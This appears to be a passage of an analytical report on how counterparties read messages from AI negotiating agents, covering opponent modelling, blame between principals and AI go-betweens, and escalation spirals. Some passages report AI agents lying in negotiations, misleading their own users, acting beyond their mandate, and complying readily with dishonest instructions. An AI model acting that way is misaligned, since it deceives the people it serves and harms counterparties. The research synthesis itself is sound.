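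Concessions lose this value if models make them freely, and older models often did. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and purpose-built software trade coloured chips under the same rules. The language models, from 2024, proposed cautious trades that left other players a substantial share of the gain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) simulated car sales with ten terms to settle. When the two sides wanted different options for a feature such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers' agents that conceded on the car model or the interior didn't get a better price in return. A buyer could easily have mistaken such a seller for one who didn't care about the interior.

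An agent's trade-offs between issues can reveal more about what its principal wants than a single concession does. If the food company's agent will pay 44 cents for delivery by Wednesday but not for longer payment terms, the reason could be a packing line about to stop, but not a habit of bluntness. The final price reveals less. In the car sales, it depended strongly on the first price either agent proposed and only weakly on how much the buyer and seller cared about price.

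A change of model can serve as a natural experiment. If the food company's agent turns polite on the day it moves to a new model but still won't go above 41 cents, the bluntness probably came from the old model and the limit from the company. The comparison is imperfect because the company may have rewritten its instructions at the same time. An agent's default manner can also shift when the model stays the same. *The Language of Bargaining*, a 2026 study of 4,320 games between agents, kept the rules and incentives constant and varied the language the agents bargained in. The outcomes changed, and the paper warns that a model that cooperates in English may turn adversarial in another language under identical instructions. The same buyer's agent might therefore treat a supplier in Mexico differently from one in Ohio without the buyer knowing.

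It would also help the owner to know how the same model behaves for other principals. If the model sends ultimatums 90% of the time by default, one from the food company's agent raises the chance of hostility only to 25%. If it sends them 5% of the time, the same message raises the chance to 51%. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that outsiders could learn a model's habits. It ran 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations each and found that every model had a stable bargaining style, which varied much less between kinds of opponent than between models. *PieArena* (2026), a ranking of negotiating agents, likewise reports that the rate of lying varies widely between model families and is uniformly low for xAI's Grok models. But the owner would have to know which model the food company uses, and even then the profile might not fit, because Pan and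 colleagues found that models bargain harder when a user is present.

### Opponent modelling in automated negotiation

Computer scientists have been automating a related inference since at least 1998, under the name *opponent modelling*. A typical program starts with a list of hypotheses about what the other side values, such as that price matters seven times as much as delivery, or the reverse. It assumes that its opponent concedes gradually, so each offer should be worth a certain amount to the opponent at that stage. The program raises the probability of hypotheses under which the offer is worth about that much and lowers the probability of the others. If a buyer's agent raises its price by three cents to keep a Wednesday delivery, the hypothesis that price matters most becomes less probable.

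*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to words. A language model turns each remark into a simple signal, such as a preference for early delivery. The probability of that signal under a given hypothesis is the weight it puts on delivery, divided by the total weight on all issues. The program multiplies this by the probability of the offer and updates its beliefs. Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dispute between six parties over building a sports facility, with 500 runs for each version. All six parties reached agreement in 62% of runs when every agent used the full method, 56% when they learned from offers alone, and 37% when they did no explicit estimation.

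The multiplication assumes that an opponent's offers and words are independent given its preferences. If the opponent is an AI agent, one habit of the model may shape both the number and the sentence around it, so the program would count the habit twice, as an owner might with five ultimatums. The method also assumes that remarks are broadly truthful. Konishi and colleagues suggest weighting words by their reliability, based on how well they match the offers, which would partly serve the same purpose as f in the formula above.

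Other opponent models assume that the opponent is rational. In the chip-trading game, the purpose-built players ruled out any valuation that would have made an opponent's acceptance or refusal irrational. They captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains, more than either the people or the language models. But they played only copies of themselves, so their assumption about opponents was probably close to true. Against an agent that sometimes accepts bad trades out of habit, a single acceptance could permanently rule out the correct valuation. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a method that limits how far any one observation can move the estimate.

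Language models also depart from theoretical benchmarks by different amounts. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, Google's flagship model, acting as a buyer, exceeded the benchmark for rational bargaining by an average of 21.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's exceeded it by 9.5. A counterparty that used that benchmark to model its opponent would misjudge both by different margins.

When its assumptions hold, this kind of inference can be very accurate. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations in which each agent had a private budget between $2,000 and $8,000. Rani then used three machine-learning methods to estimate the budget from visible behavior, such as the offers and their timing. The estimates came within 5% of the range's width 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. After Rani added random noise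 to the offers, methods trained on the original offers succeeded only 33% to 40% of the time. However, the simulated offers all followed one formula that rises to the budget by the last round, so they were bound to reveal it. Real negotiators have reason to hide their limits. As Yang and Nyarko (2026) recount in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, bargaining theory predicts that buyers understate what a thing is worth to them and sellers overstate it.

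Even a perfect opponent model identifies only what the agent is pursuing. The carton maker's software might eventually infer the 45-cent limit that the purchasing manager typed in, but not that the company would pay more to keep its packing line running, because that fact doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

### Whether language models can read intentions

The carton maker's own agent may do much of the interpreting, so it matters how well language models infer what someone else is trying to do. Quan, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (January 2026) with a word game for six players. Five players get the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, gets a related one, such as "apple". Nobody, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word truthfully in a sentence, and then everyone votes to eliminate someone. The spy wins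 by surviving until two players remain or by forcing repeated ties.

Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player, each running on four models that were already old, including GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x22B. The basic player reasoned directly from the descriptions. The second guessed everyone's role before deciding what to write or how to vote. The third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical consistency. Each pairing played 30 games on each model. As spies, the basic players won 9.58% of their games on average, those that guessed roles won 13.75%, and those with the theorem prover won 17.08%.

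Over the 240 games that each kind of player had as the spy, those rates come to 23, 33 and 41 wins. The ten-win gap between the basic players and those that guessed roles could easily be luck, but the eighteen-win gap between the basic players and those with the prover probably isn't. A spy's success also depends on writing descriptions that blend in, so the win rate doesn't measure inference alone. The low rates suggest that the other players were good at spotting the odd one out, since a spy would survive random voting about a third of the time. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduces "intention" to which of two similar words a player holds, which is very different from working out why a customer has set a deadline.

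Newer tests use bargaining, with mixed results. In the simulated car sales, Cosentino and colleagues gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities and then examined the agents' written reasoning. Agents without the list still identified those priorities better than chance, and buyers with it were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. But having the list didn't reliably help, so an agent can evidently understand the other side and still respond badly. When only the seller had the list, the seller did slightly worse than with no list and the buyer did better.

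Zhang and colleagues gave models a harder problem, a simulated opponent whose reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were all hidden. Fixed rules determined the opponent's offers, and a separate language model put them into words. After each round, the model under test reported its beliefs about the opponent. For every leading model, the overall error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, and beliefs about stance were the least accurate. Of the three hidden traits, stance is the closest to what the carton maker's owner wants to know. The way language models weigh evidence in general may partly explain these errors. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that they roughly follow Bayes' rule but depart from it in predictable ways, even when prompted to follow it.

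Some simulated opponents used wording that reflected their stance, while others used wording that revealed little about it. All 13 models captured less of the available gain when the wording reflected the opponent's stance. The difference was up to 6.3 percentage points, but it was statistically clear for only nine models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to friendly language drawing excessive concessions and pressure making the models' play brittle. An agent that is easily swayed by tone will do badly against another agent whose tone is only a default.

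A model's own stakes may distort its beliefs about a partner more than tone does. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 negotiations between agents, followed by 2,880 tests that each altered one detail of a finished transcript and asked a model again what the partner wanted. Changing what the model itself had at stake affected its answer much more than rewriting the tone did, even though nothing about the partner had changed. The models also predicted their partners' stated beliefs more accurately than the facts those beliefs were about. If the carton maker's agent behaves the same way, its account of what the food company wants could depend on how badly the carton maker needs the order.

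A model can also fail to recognize that an opponent has no intention at all. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that in repeated games where each side chooses whether to cooperate or betray, a model correctly identified an opponent that moved at random only 26% of the time. It still made the best move 87% of the time, because constant betrayal is a safe response to an opponent one can't read. The mistake therefore did little harm. A similar mistake could hurt the carton maker's owner, because the right reply to the ultimatum depends on what lies behind it.

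Language models may also expect too little malice by default. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 12B why an employee had reported colleagues for giving customers misleading advice, or had kept quiet, and compared its answers with people's answers from an earlier study. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of the people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a wish. The study covered office whistleblowing, so the result may not carry over to negotiation.

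If readers underestimate how likely a principal is to be hostile, their charity could hide the mistake of trusting an agent's words. For example, a reader might start with a 5% chance of hostility, when the correct figure is 20%, and assume that the agent conveys the principal's intentions perfectly. After an ultimatum, this reader will put the chance at 30%, which is close to the correct 28% only because the two errors nearly cancel. After a courteous message, both errors lower the estimate, and the reader will put the chance at about 1% when it should be 14%.

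### Inferring the person behind the agent

None of these tests requires a reader to separate a principal's wishes from an agent's habits. The players in the word game have no principals, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) points out that the agents in *TERMS-Bench* negotiate for themselves, without a mandate. The simulated car buyers and sellers have private preferences that readers must identify, but nobody varied how faithfully the agents conveyed them. Liu's own test does include a principal, whose mandate sometimes tightens partway through, but it measures whether the agent serves that principal properly, not what the other side can infer. It also shows that inference is sometimes unnecessary, because the 17 models tested revealed their principal's reservation price outright in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

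The closest test comes from privacy research. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked how much an outsider, such as a service provider, could learn about a user by making ordinary requests to the user's agent. Because an agent's choice may reflect the request or the model's general behaviour as well as the user, their method looks only at choices the request left open and checks whether the same explanation holds in a different task. If an agent recommends vegetarian restaurants without being asked to, the user may be vegetarian. If it later picks vegetarian catering for an event, that becomes more likely.

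Li and colleagues scored the outsider's conclusions from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the information the agent held about its user. Conclusions drawn from the text of a single reply scored 0.003. About 15 further requests, each chosen based on the earlier answers, raised the score to 0.65. The same number of requests in a fixed order raised it only to 0.28, so the choice of questions mattered more than the number. Even with the full method, about 37% of the outsider's claims did not match the agent's information, though some may have been correct but worded differently.

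These results are encouraging for a supplier that deals with the same agent for years, but less so for an owner who has two hours to answer one message. They also concern lasting preferences, such as diet, whereas an intention towards a particular supplier may change within a week. Changing the task does not fully separate the user's preferences from the model's tendencies either. The method discards generic suggestions, but a model that leaned towards vegetarian food for everyone could still pass the check. A direct test would give the same model to hostile and cooperative principals, give each principal several models, and ask readers on the other side to identify the hostile principals.

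## Whom people blame for what a go-between does

People retaliate much more against harm they believe somebody chose than against the same harm when nobody chose it. So even if the carton maker's owner estimates the odds correctly, whether the food company loses a supplier over "41 cents, final offer" depends partly on whom the owner blames, which could be the purchasing manager, the agent or the provider. Economists have measured how people divide blame between a principal and a human go-between. There is less evidence on AI go-betweens, and most of it concerns what principals ask machines to do, with little on how other people judge them for it.

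### Chosen and unchosen unfairness

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Many people reject small offers even though they lose money by doing so. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) found that responders accepted small offers more often when a random device had made them than when a person had.

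Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, credited Blount with giving both groups the same spread of offers but pointed out two flaws. When the proposers were human, participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count, so unlike participants in the random version, they had already thought about the decision from the proposer's side. In another version, Blount told participants that other people had made the offers when in fact the experimenters had, and some participants may have guessed this.

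Falk and colleagues ran a different game with 112 students in Zurich. Both players in a pair started with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second player could then send points back as a reward or spend points on punishment, where each point spent took three from the first player. In one version the first player chose the opening move. In the other, an experimenter determined it by rolling two ten-sided dice at the second player's desk. The dice made each move as likely as it had been when people chose in an earlier experiment, so they were no harsher than people.

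When the first player chose to take 6 points, they lost an average of 8.09 points to the second player's punishment. When dice determined the same move, they lost 1.43. A chosen gift of 6 points earned an average reward of 6.55 points, compared with 1.39 for a random one. With the dice, 30% of second players neither rewarded nor punished any move, while every second player responded to at least one move when a person chose. In Falk and colleagues' regression, the response was about 1.2 points for every point taken or given by choice and 0.3 for every point moved by chance, so roughly three quarters of the reaction depended on somebody having chosen. The true share may be smaller, because the second players committed to their responses in advance, and people who imagine the dice taking 6 points may be calmer than people who have just watched it happen.

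A person can also choose an unfair offer because the alternatives were worse. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier ultimatum experiment in which the proposer had only two options, one of which was to keep 8 points and offer 2. Responders rejected that offer 44% of the time when the other option was an even split, but only 9% of the time when it was to keep all 10 points. They connect this result to how politicians and business leaders like to say that there is no alternative. The food company would make the same appeal if it told the carton maker that finance had capped the price at 41 cents.

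How a buyer arrives at a price has a similar effect in procurement. In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017) gave a powerful buyer a choice of two sellers. Low prices led to significantly less punishment when an auction set them than when the buyer dictated the same terms. A price of 41 cents would probably cause less resentment if it resulted from bidding among suppliers' agents than it does in a message that ends with a deadline.

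If an agent's bluntness is only a default, it resembles the dice. In the earlier illustration, where a model sends ultimatums half the time whoever it works for, one blunt message had a 17% chance of reflecting the principal. Someone who punished in proportion to that chance would land between the two averages that Falk and colleagues measured, at 1.43 + 0.17 × (8.09 − 1.43), or about 2.6 points, which is less than a third of the punishment for a deliberate act. There is no evidence that people scale their anger this way, but the figure gives a benchmark for over-blaming. The comparison with the dice also understates the food company's responsibility, because the company decided to use an agent, whereas the first player in the dice game didn't choose to use dice.

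### How much blame a human delegate absorbs

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied people who deliberately hand over a decision. A "dictator" had to divide 20 points among four people, either fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a potential delegate and 1 each for two receivers. The dictator could choose a split or leave the decision to the delegate, who couldn't refuse. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others. In a second version, the dictator could hand the decision to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split, and the fourth person was only a bystander.

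| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the delegate or bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose it, but could have delegated | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Human delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator chose it, but could have rolled the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators escaped about 70% of the punishment when they delegated to a person and about 35% when they delegated to a die. How much blame the food company can escape may therefore depend on whether the carton maker's owner sees the company's agent as a decision-maker or as a randomising device that the company switched on.

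Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula for a delegating principal's share of the responsibility:

R = (β − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the unfair outcome before anyone acts, and β is its probability once the principal has delegated. If delegating doesn't raise the probability, R is zero. The delegate bears the rest of the responsibility. When a die decides, the principal bears all the responsibility, because Bartling and Fischbacher assume that chance can't be responsible.

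Suppose suppliers expect an ultimatum with 30% of orders. If a buyer adopts an agent known to send ultimatums 80% of the time, it would bear 71% of the responsibility when the agent sends one. If the agent is known to send them 40% of the time, the buyer would bear 14%. On this view, a firm is to blame for picking an agent known to be aggressive even if it never asked for aggression. If suppliers instead see the agent as a randomizing device, like a die, the buyer bears full responsibility for the ultimatum in both cases.

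The formula predicted punishment better than theories based only on outcomes or intentions, but people didn't follow it exactly. With the frequencies that Bartling and Fischbacher observed, p was 39% and β was 40%, so receivers who guessed both correctly should have assigned the delegating dictator about 2% of the responsibility, but 25% of the points receivers took from the pair came from the dictator. Receivers may have guessed wrong, or they may have resented the dictator for passing up a chance to be fair. They were also more lenient than the formula predicted after a roll of the die.

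An AI agent has no money to lose, so an angry supplier can't fine it as the receivers fined the delegate. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) suggests that the blame may not return to the principal either. In the experiment, a dictator could keep money from a poorer player directly or take it from an intermediary, who then had less to pass on. An onlooker, who could punish only the dictator, punished less when the money came through the intermediary, even if the intermediary was completely passive. Coffman's participants played all four roles in turn, which raises a concern like the one about Blount's experiment.

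A powerless delegate can draw blame too. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) gave the delegate only two options, both unfair, and dictators who delegated still escaped some of the punishment. The delegate was punished more than when the dictator had chosen one of those options directly, but not when the delegate could only start a random draw. The appearance of choosing seems to be what attracts blame, and an AI agent that writes fluently about its position may appear to choose even when its mandate left it no choice.

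Bartling and Fischbacher describe an ultimatum experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which responders were more willing to accept unfair offers from a paid delegate, possibly because a rejection would also have lost the delegate the payment. That reason for leniency doesn't apply to the food company's AI agent, because nobody at the company loses a commission if the owner turns the agent down.

Principals quickly learn to use this protection. Only 17% of dictators delegated when receivers couldn't punish, compared with 56% when they could. With punishment possible, delegating earned more on average (5.93 points) than choosing either the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73). In a version with ten rounds, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers kept sparing those who delegated until the end. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber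 (2010) found that principals tended to pick the delegates who would give away the least, which made outcomes less fair. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's summary, Hamman et al. explain this by saying that the principal feels less responsible and the delegate feels that they are only carrying out orders.

Delegating the announcement has the opposite effect from delegating the decision. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients how the decision-maker had divided the money. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson had delivered the unfair news, which Garofalo and Rott attribute to the spokesperson's style of delivery. This may be the closest human parallel to the carton maker's case. If the purchasing manager set the price and the model chose the words,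 the food company delegated only the announcement, and it might have kept more goodwill by phoning the carton maker instead.

### Reading character into behaviour

Participants in these experiments knew who had made each decision, but the carton maker's owner has to guess. Such guesses can be biased by the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character or wishes and to give too little weight to their circumstances. Jones and Harris (1967) asked students to judge what the writers of essays for and against Fidel Castro really thought of him. Even when the students knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they judged those who had defended Castro to be more favourable to him than those who had opposed him. An agent's principal may have even less connection with the agent's words than those writers had with their essays, having neither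 written nor seen them.

*Hostile attribution bias* is the tendency to see ambiguous harm as deliberate, and its strength varies widely from person to person. In 1980 the psychologist Kenneth Dodge let boys discover that another boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. When the cause was unclear, boys with a reputation for aggression reacted as if the damage had been deliberate, while other boys reacted as if it had been an accident. By analogy, a supplier that a large customer once dropped without warning might be quicker to see later harm as deliberate, though Dodge didn't test this.

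The two biases affect different parts of the Bayesian calculation. Treating every word as the principal's own sets the fidelity at 1, and suspicion raises the prior probability of hostility. After the ultimatum, the carton maker's owner should put the chance of hostility at 28%. An owner who makes only the fidelity error gets 67%, one who allows correctly for the model but starts from a prior of 50% gets 61%, and one who makes both errors gets 89%. Telling the owner how the model usually writes would correct only the fidelity error, so a suspicious owner who accepted the explanation could still think hostility more likely than not.

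### When the go-between is a machine

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, ran one of the first experiments on whether people shift blame from each other to software. Participants chatted through a messaging app, with or without AI-generated suggested replies, in conversations that went either well or badly. When a conversation with AI suggestions went badly, people held the AI partly responsible and blamed their partner less. The suggestions also increased trust between the partners. This early form of the technology only suggested short replies, which people could ignore. If people excuse a partner who chose to send such a reply, they might be even more forgiving of one who never saw the message, or they might just as easily resent that partner for not bothering to take part.

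The title borrows a phrase that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined for the reverse problem, in which people blame someone with little control over an automated system when it fails. Matt Robb, the keyboard seller whose agent arranged a pickup without his knowledge, was in that position.

Software can also protect people who do want something improper. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people requested more cheating when they could be less explicit about what they wanted. Participants reported die rolls they had seen in private, and higher numbers earned them more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% asked for honesty when they had to write explicit rules telling a machine what to report for each number, and about half did when they trained the machine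 by choosing example data. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues attribute this partly to plausible deniability, which makes an agent's instructions poor evidence of the user's innocence. A purchasing manager who tells an agent to "maximise savings", hoping it will bully small suppliers, can truthfully say that nobody told it to. A manager who typed the same words without that hope would leave an identical record. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do, only about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from human agents. Outside raters, however, judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest requests.

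Machines carried out dishonest requests more readily than people did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with 42% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, and GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a tax-evasion game, the rates were 26% and 61%. Köbis and colleagues found the same difference with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now well out of date, so the rates are historical, but the reasoning behind them still applies because human agents risk feeling ashamed and can refuse.

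An obedient go-between's actions are better evidence of what its principal asked for. Suppose one principal in five asks for full cheating, and agents that disobey report honestly. At the compliance rates in the die-roll task, the chance that the principal had asked for cheating would be 13% after an honest report from a human agent and less than 2% after one from GPT-4. Obedience also weakens the excuse that the agent did it, at least for acts that a model rarely commits unless someone asks. It doesn't help the carton maker's owner, whose problem is a tone that the model may adopt unprompted.

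Other experiments suggest that acting through a machine can make people behave better. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they would have if driving themselves, apparently because programming made the selfish short-term reward less prominent in their minds. Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on human intermediaries. Their 2018 paper, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, had already reported that concern for fairness changes when an agent acts for someone. Mell, Lucas and Gratch note that people may be more inclined to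 fairness when they negotiate through an artificial agent than when they negotiate directly. They add that experience with an agent can change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically, so people may not stay as fair as they gain experience.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Köbis and colleagues. Programming a car in advance pushes a driver to think in terms of a general rule, and cooperation may look better as a rule than it does in traffic. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone avoid thinking about the rule. Until someone tests which effect is stronger in negotiation, a counterparty shouldn't treat the use of an agent as a sign of good or bad intentions.

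The person facing the agent may also behave worse than usual. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to be more selfish when computer players were present. It also cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a human. An owner who would never lie to the purchasing manager about a rival order might lie about it to the manager's agent, although the manager's firm would bear the cost either way.

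### Over-blaming the principal, or letting it hide

This evidence supports two opposite predictions. Counterparties may blame a principal for its model's defaults, just as Jones and Harris's readers attributed assigned opinions to the writers. Or they may blame the agent, as receivers blamed the human delegate, and excuse a hostile principal. Both mistakes can happen in the same market, and an owner could even make both about the same customer, blaming the customer for a tone that came from the model and excusing the customer for a price the customer set.

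Over-blaming is more likely when the reader can't see how the same model treats other people, because the model's habit then looks like a personal slight. A history of bad dealings would have the same effect. So would an obvious alternative to what the agent did, if the difference between 44% and 9% rejections carries over to this setting. For example, a supplier who knows the agent has a courtesy setting will ask why the buyer didn't use it. Blame is also likely to fall on the principal when the go-between appears to be delivering a decision already made, as in Garofalo and Rott's experiment. Messages that begin "we have decided" encourage that impression, whoever wrote them.

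A hostile principal has the best chance of hiding its intent when its agent seems to make its own decisions and the instructions are vague enough to fit an innocent explanation. Well-publicised mistakes by AI agents would help by giving every principal a ready excuse. If the excuse works, firms with something to hide have the most reason to adopt agents, and counterparties ought to become more suspicious of anyone who uses one. But the receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's ten-round game didn't become more suspicious, even as more dictators delegated. The game was much shorter than the six years of box purchases, and the experimenters randomly reshuffled the anonymous groups every round, so receivers, unlike the carton maker's owner, couldn't tell whether one particular dictator's delegates kept making unfair choices.

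Researchers still have to rely largely on analogy to judge whether a principal's reputation survives its agent's conduct. They do not appear to have published any experiment in which AI agents negotiate on both sides and the people behind them are then asked whom they blame. Pan and colleagues came close in one respect by running some negotiations with a user behind each agent. But other models played the users, and the researchers recorded the agents' conduct, not the users' opinions of each other.

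Agents in the experiment sometimes misled their own users, so the reader's own agent could also be to blame, a possibility that none of the experiments with human delegates included. If the carton maker's agent reports that the buyer "refuses to move", the owner can check this without contacting the food company by reading the messages the two agents exchanged.

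## How a misreading turns into escalation

Suppose the carton maker's owner blames the purchasing manager for "41 cents, final offer" and responds by cutting the food company's credit from 60 days to 30. The manager never saw the five o'clock deadline that the agent added, so to the manager, a supplier of six years seems to have turned hostile for no reason. If the manager retaliates, this becomes *escalation*, a sequence in which each side answers the other with a more hostile act. Political scientists have studied such sequences between states, and game theorists have studied them in repeated games with errors. Evidence from commerce between AI agents is missing, so applying these ideas to the carton maker is arguing by analogy.

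### The spiral model and its rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis's *spiral model* is the best-known account of how two sides can quarrel without either wanting to. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes how each side wrongly sees the other as a menace to its vital interests, relies on threats for protection, and so gives the other side reason to be afraid. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a government underrates how aggressive its own conduct is, believes that the other side's behaviour forced it to act, and assumes that the other side knows this. When the other side reacts, the government sees unprovoked malice and punishes harder, believing that its first punishment was too mild.

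In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to China's constant hostility.

Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders like to think well of themselves and partly because threats are more dramatic than cooperation. For example, American officials drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. Similarly, a supplier may remember one ultimatum better than six years of invoices paid on time. Jervis also observes that when another state does something unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misjudged its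 motives rather than its situation. The carton maker's owner would make this mistake by suspecting malice before considering that a packing line was about to run out of boxes.

AI agents make a spiral easier to start in one respect, because the people they act for may not know what the other side is reacting to. Acheson knew that American troops were moving north, though he misjudged how this looked from China. The purchasing manager doesn't know about the deadline, so can't consider how it looks to the other side.

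The rival account is the *deterrence model*, which Jervis also calls the World War II model. The danger in this model is that an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, and the mistake is to excuse real hostility. In Jervis's view, Britain and France would have gone to war far sooner, while they were still the stronger side, if they had read Hitler correctly. According to the teaching note, this model needs two misperceptions. The conciliatory side wrongly expects a concession to satisfy the aggressor, and the aggressor, having won one concession, wrongly dismisses the warning that eventually follows. The carton maker might accept 41 cents and then 39, then refuse 37 and mean it, but the food company might not believe the refusal until deliveries stop.

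The two models recommend opposite policies, but Jervis argues that their supporters mostly disagree about what a particular adversary wants, and much less about theory. That brings the problem back to the probability of hostility. Retaliation is the better choice when

P(H) × E > P(C) × A

where E is the cost of excusing a hostile customer and A is the cost of punishing a cooperative one. In the earlier illustration, an owner who allowed for the model's habits put the chance of hostility at 28%. That owner should retaliate only if E is more than about 2.6 times A. An owner who took every word as the food company's own put the chance at 67%, and would retaliate even if E were only half of A. A supplier with one big customer and a supplier with thirty small ones could therefore read the message identically and still be right to answer it differently.

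The teaching note also lists conditions that make concessions riskier, and several apply to commerce. Giving in to a strong party is more dangerous because it will probably conclude that its threats worked. Giving in to a baseless claim sets a wider precedent than giving in to a fair one, so the owner loses less by agreeing to 43 cents "because pulp is cheaper this quarter" than by agreeing to 43 cents because of a deadline. Concessions are also riskier when they change what the other side can do next. A supplier that hands over its cost breakdown strengthens the buyer's position in every later negotiation, whereas a one-off discount ends once the order ships.

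A spiral doesn't prove that anyone misread anything. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, and Jervis argues that the exchange of threats mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, goes further and describes a kind that involves no misperception, in which a state knows that its defences will threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. Similarly, when a food company approves a second carton supplier in case the first has a fire, both the company and its old supplier know that this makes the company safer and the supplier less secure.

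### How small misreadings add up

A simple model shows how much difference the strength of each side's reaction can make. Suppose two firms respond to each other in rounds. Each sees the other's actual hostility plus an extra amount, b, that isn't there, and answers with k times what it sees. If both settle at the same level of hostility, h, then

h = k(h + b), which gives h = kb / (1 − k)

With b at 1 and k at 0.5, hostility settles at 1. With k at 0.9 it settles at 9, although the misreading is no larger. If k is 1 or more, hostility never settles. It rises by b every round when k is exactly 1, and by a growing amount each round when k is higher. Neither firm wants this hostility, which would never have started with b at zero.

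This model descends from the arms-race model of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist. In Richardson's equations, each country arms in response to the other's arms and its own standing grievances, and the cost of arming holds it back. *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (Poast, 2021) traces a line from Richardson to Jervis and quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe what "people would do if they did not stop to think". The description fits an agent well if it answers every hard message with a matching one and has no instruction to ask why the message came.

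If the two firms' reaction strengths differ, hostility still levels off as long as the product of the two strengths is less than 1. A firm with a k of 1.2 would escalate without limit against a copy of itself, but with a partner whose k is 0.5, the two settle at 4.5 and 2.75 (with b at 1 for both). Accurate reading by only one firm helps less than one might hope, because that firm still responds to hostility that has become real. If both firms have a k of 0.9 and only one misreads, the misreading firm settles at 4.7 and the other at 4.3.

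Blame affects the model through k, the strength of each side's reaction. In the Zurich experiment by Falk and colleagues, people retaliated with about 1.2 points for each point the other player chose to take, and about 0.3 for each point taken by a roll of the dice. If those figures were values of k, hostility would grow without limit between people who believed the other side meant it, and would settle at 0.43 between people who attributed it to chance. The experiment had only one round of retaliation, so the figures shouldn't be taken literally as values of k.

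In the model, firmness always provokes firmness, which leaves out the deterrence view. An opportunist presses harder when the other side is soft, so its k is negative. An observer also can't infer the cause of hostility from its level. If each firm had a genuine grievance worth 0.9 and misread nothing, a k of 0.9 would again take them to 9.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

In the model above, the misreading persists. A single misreading is less dangerous when k is below 1, because each reply is weaker than the last and the quarrel fades. When k is exactly 1, the replies stay equally strong and the quarrel never fades. Game theorists know this case best, because it matches *tit-for-tat*, the rule of answering each act with the same act.

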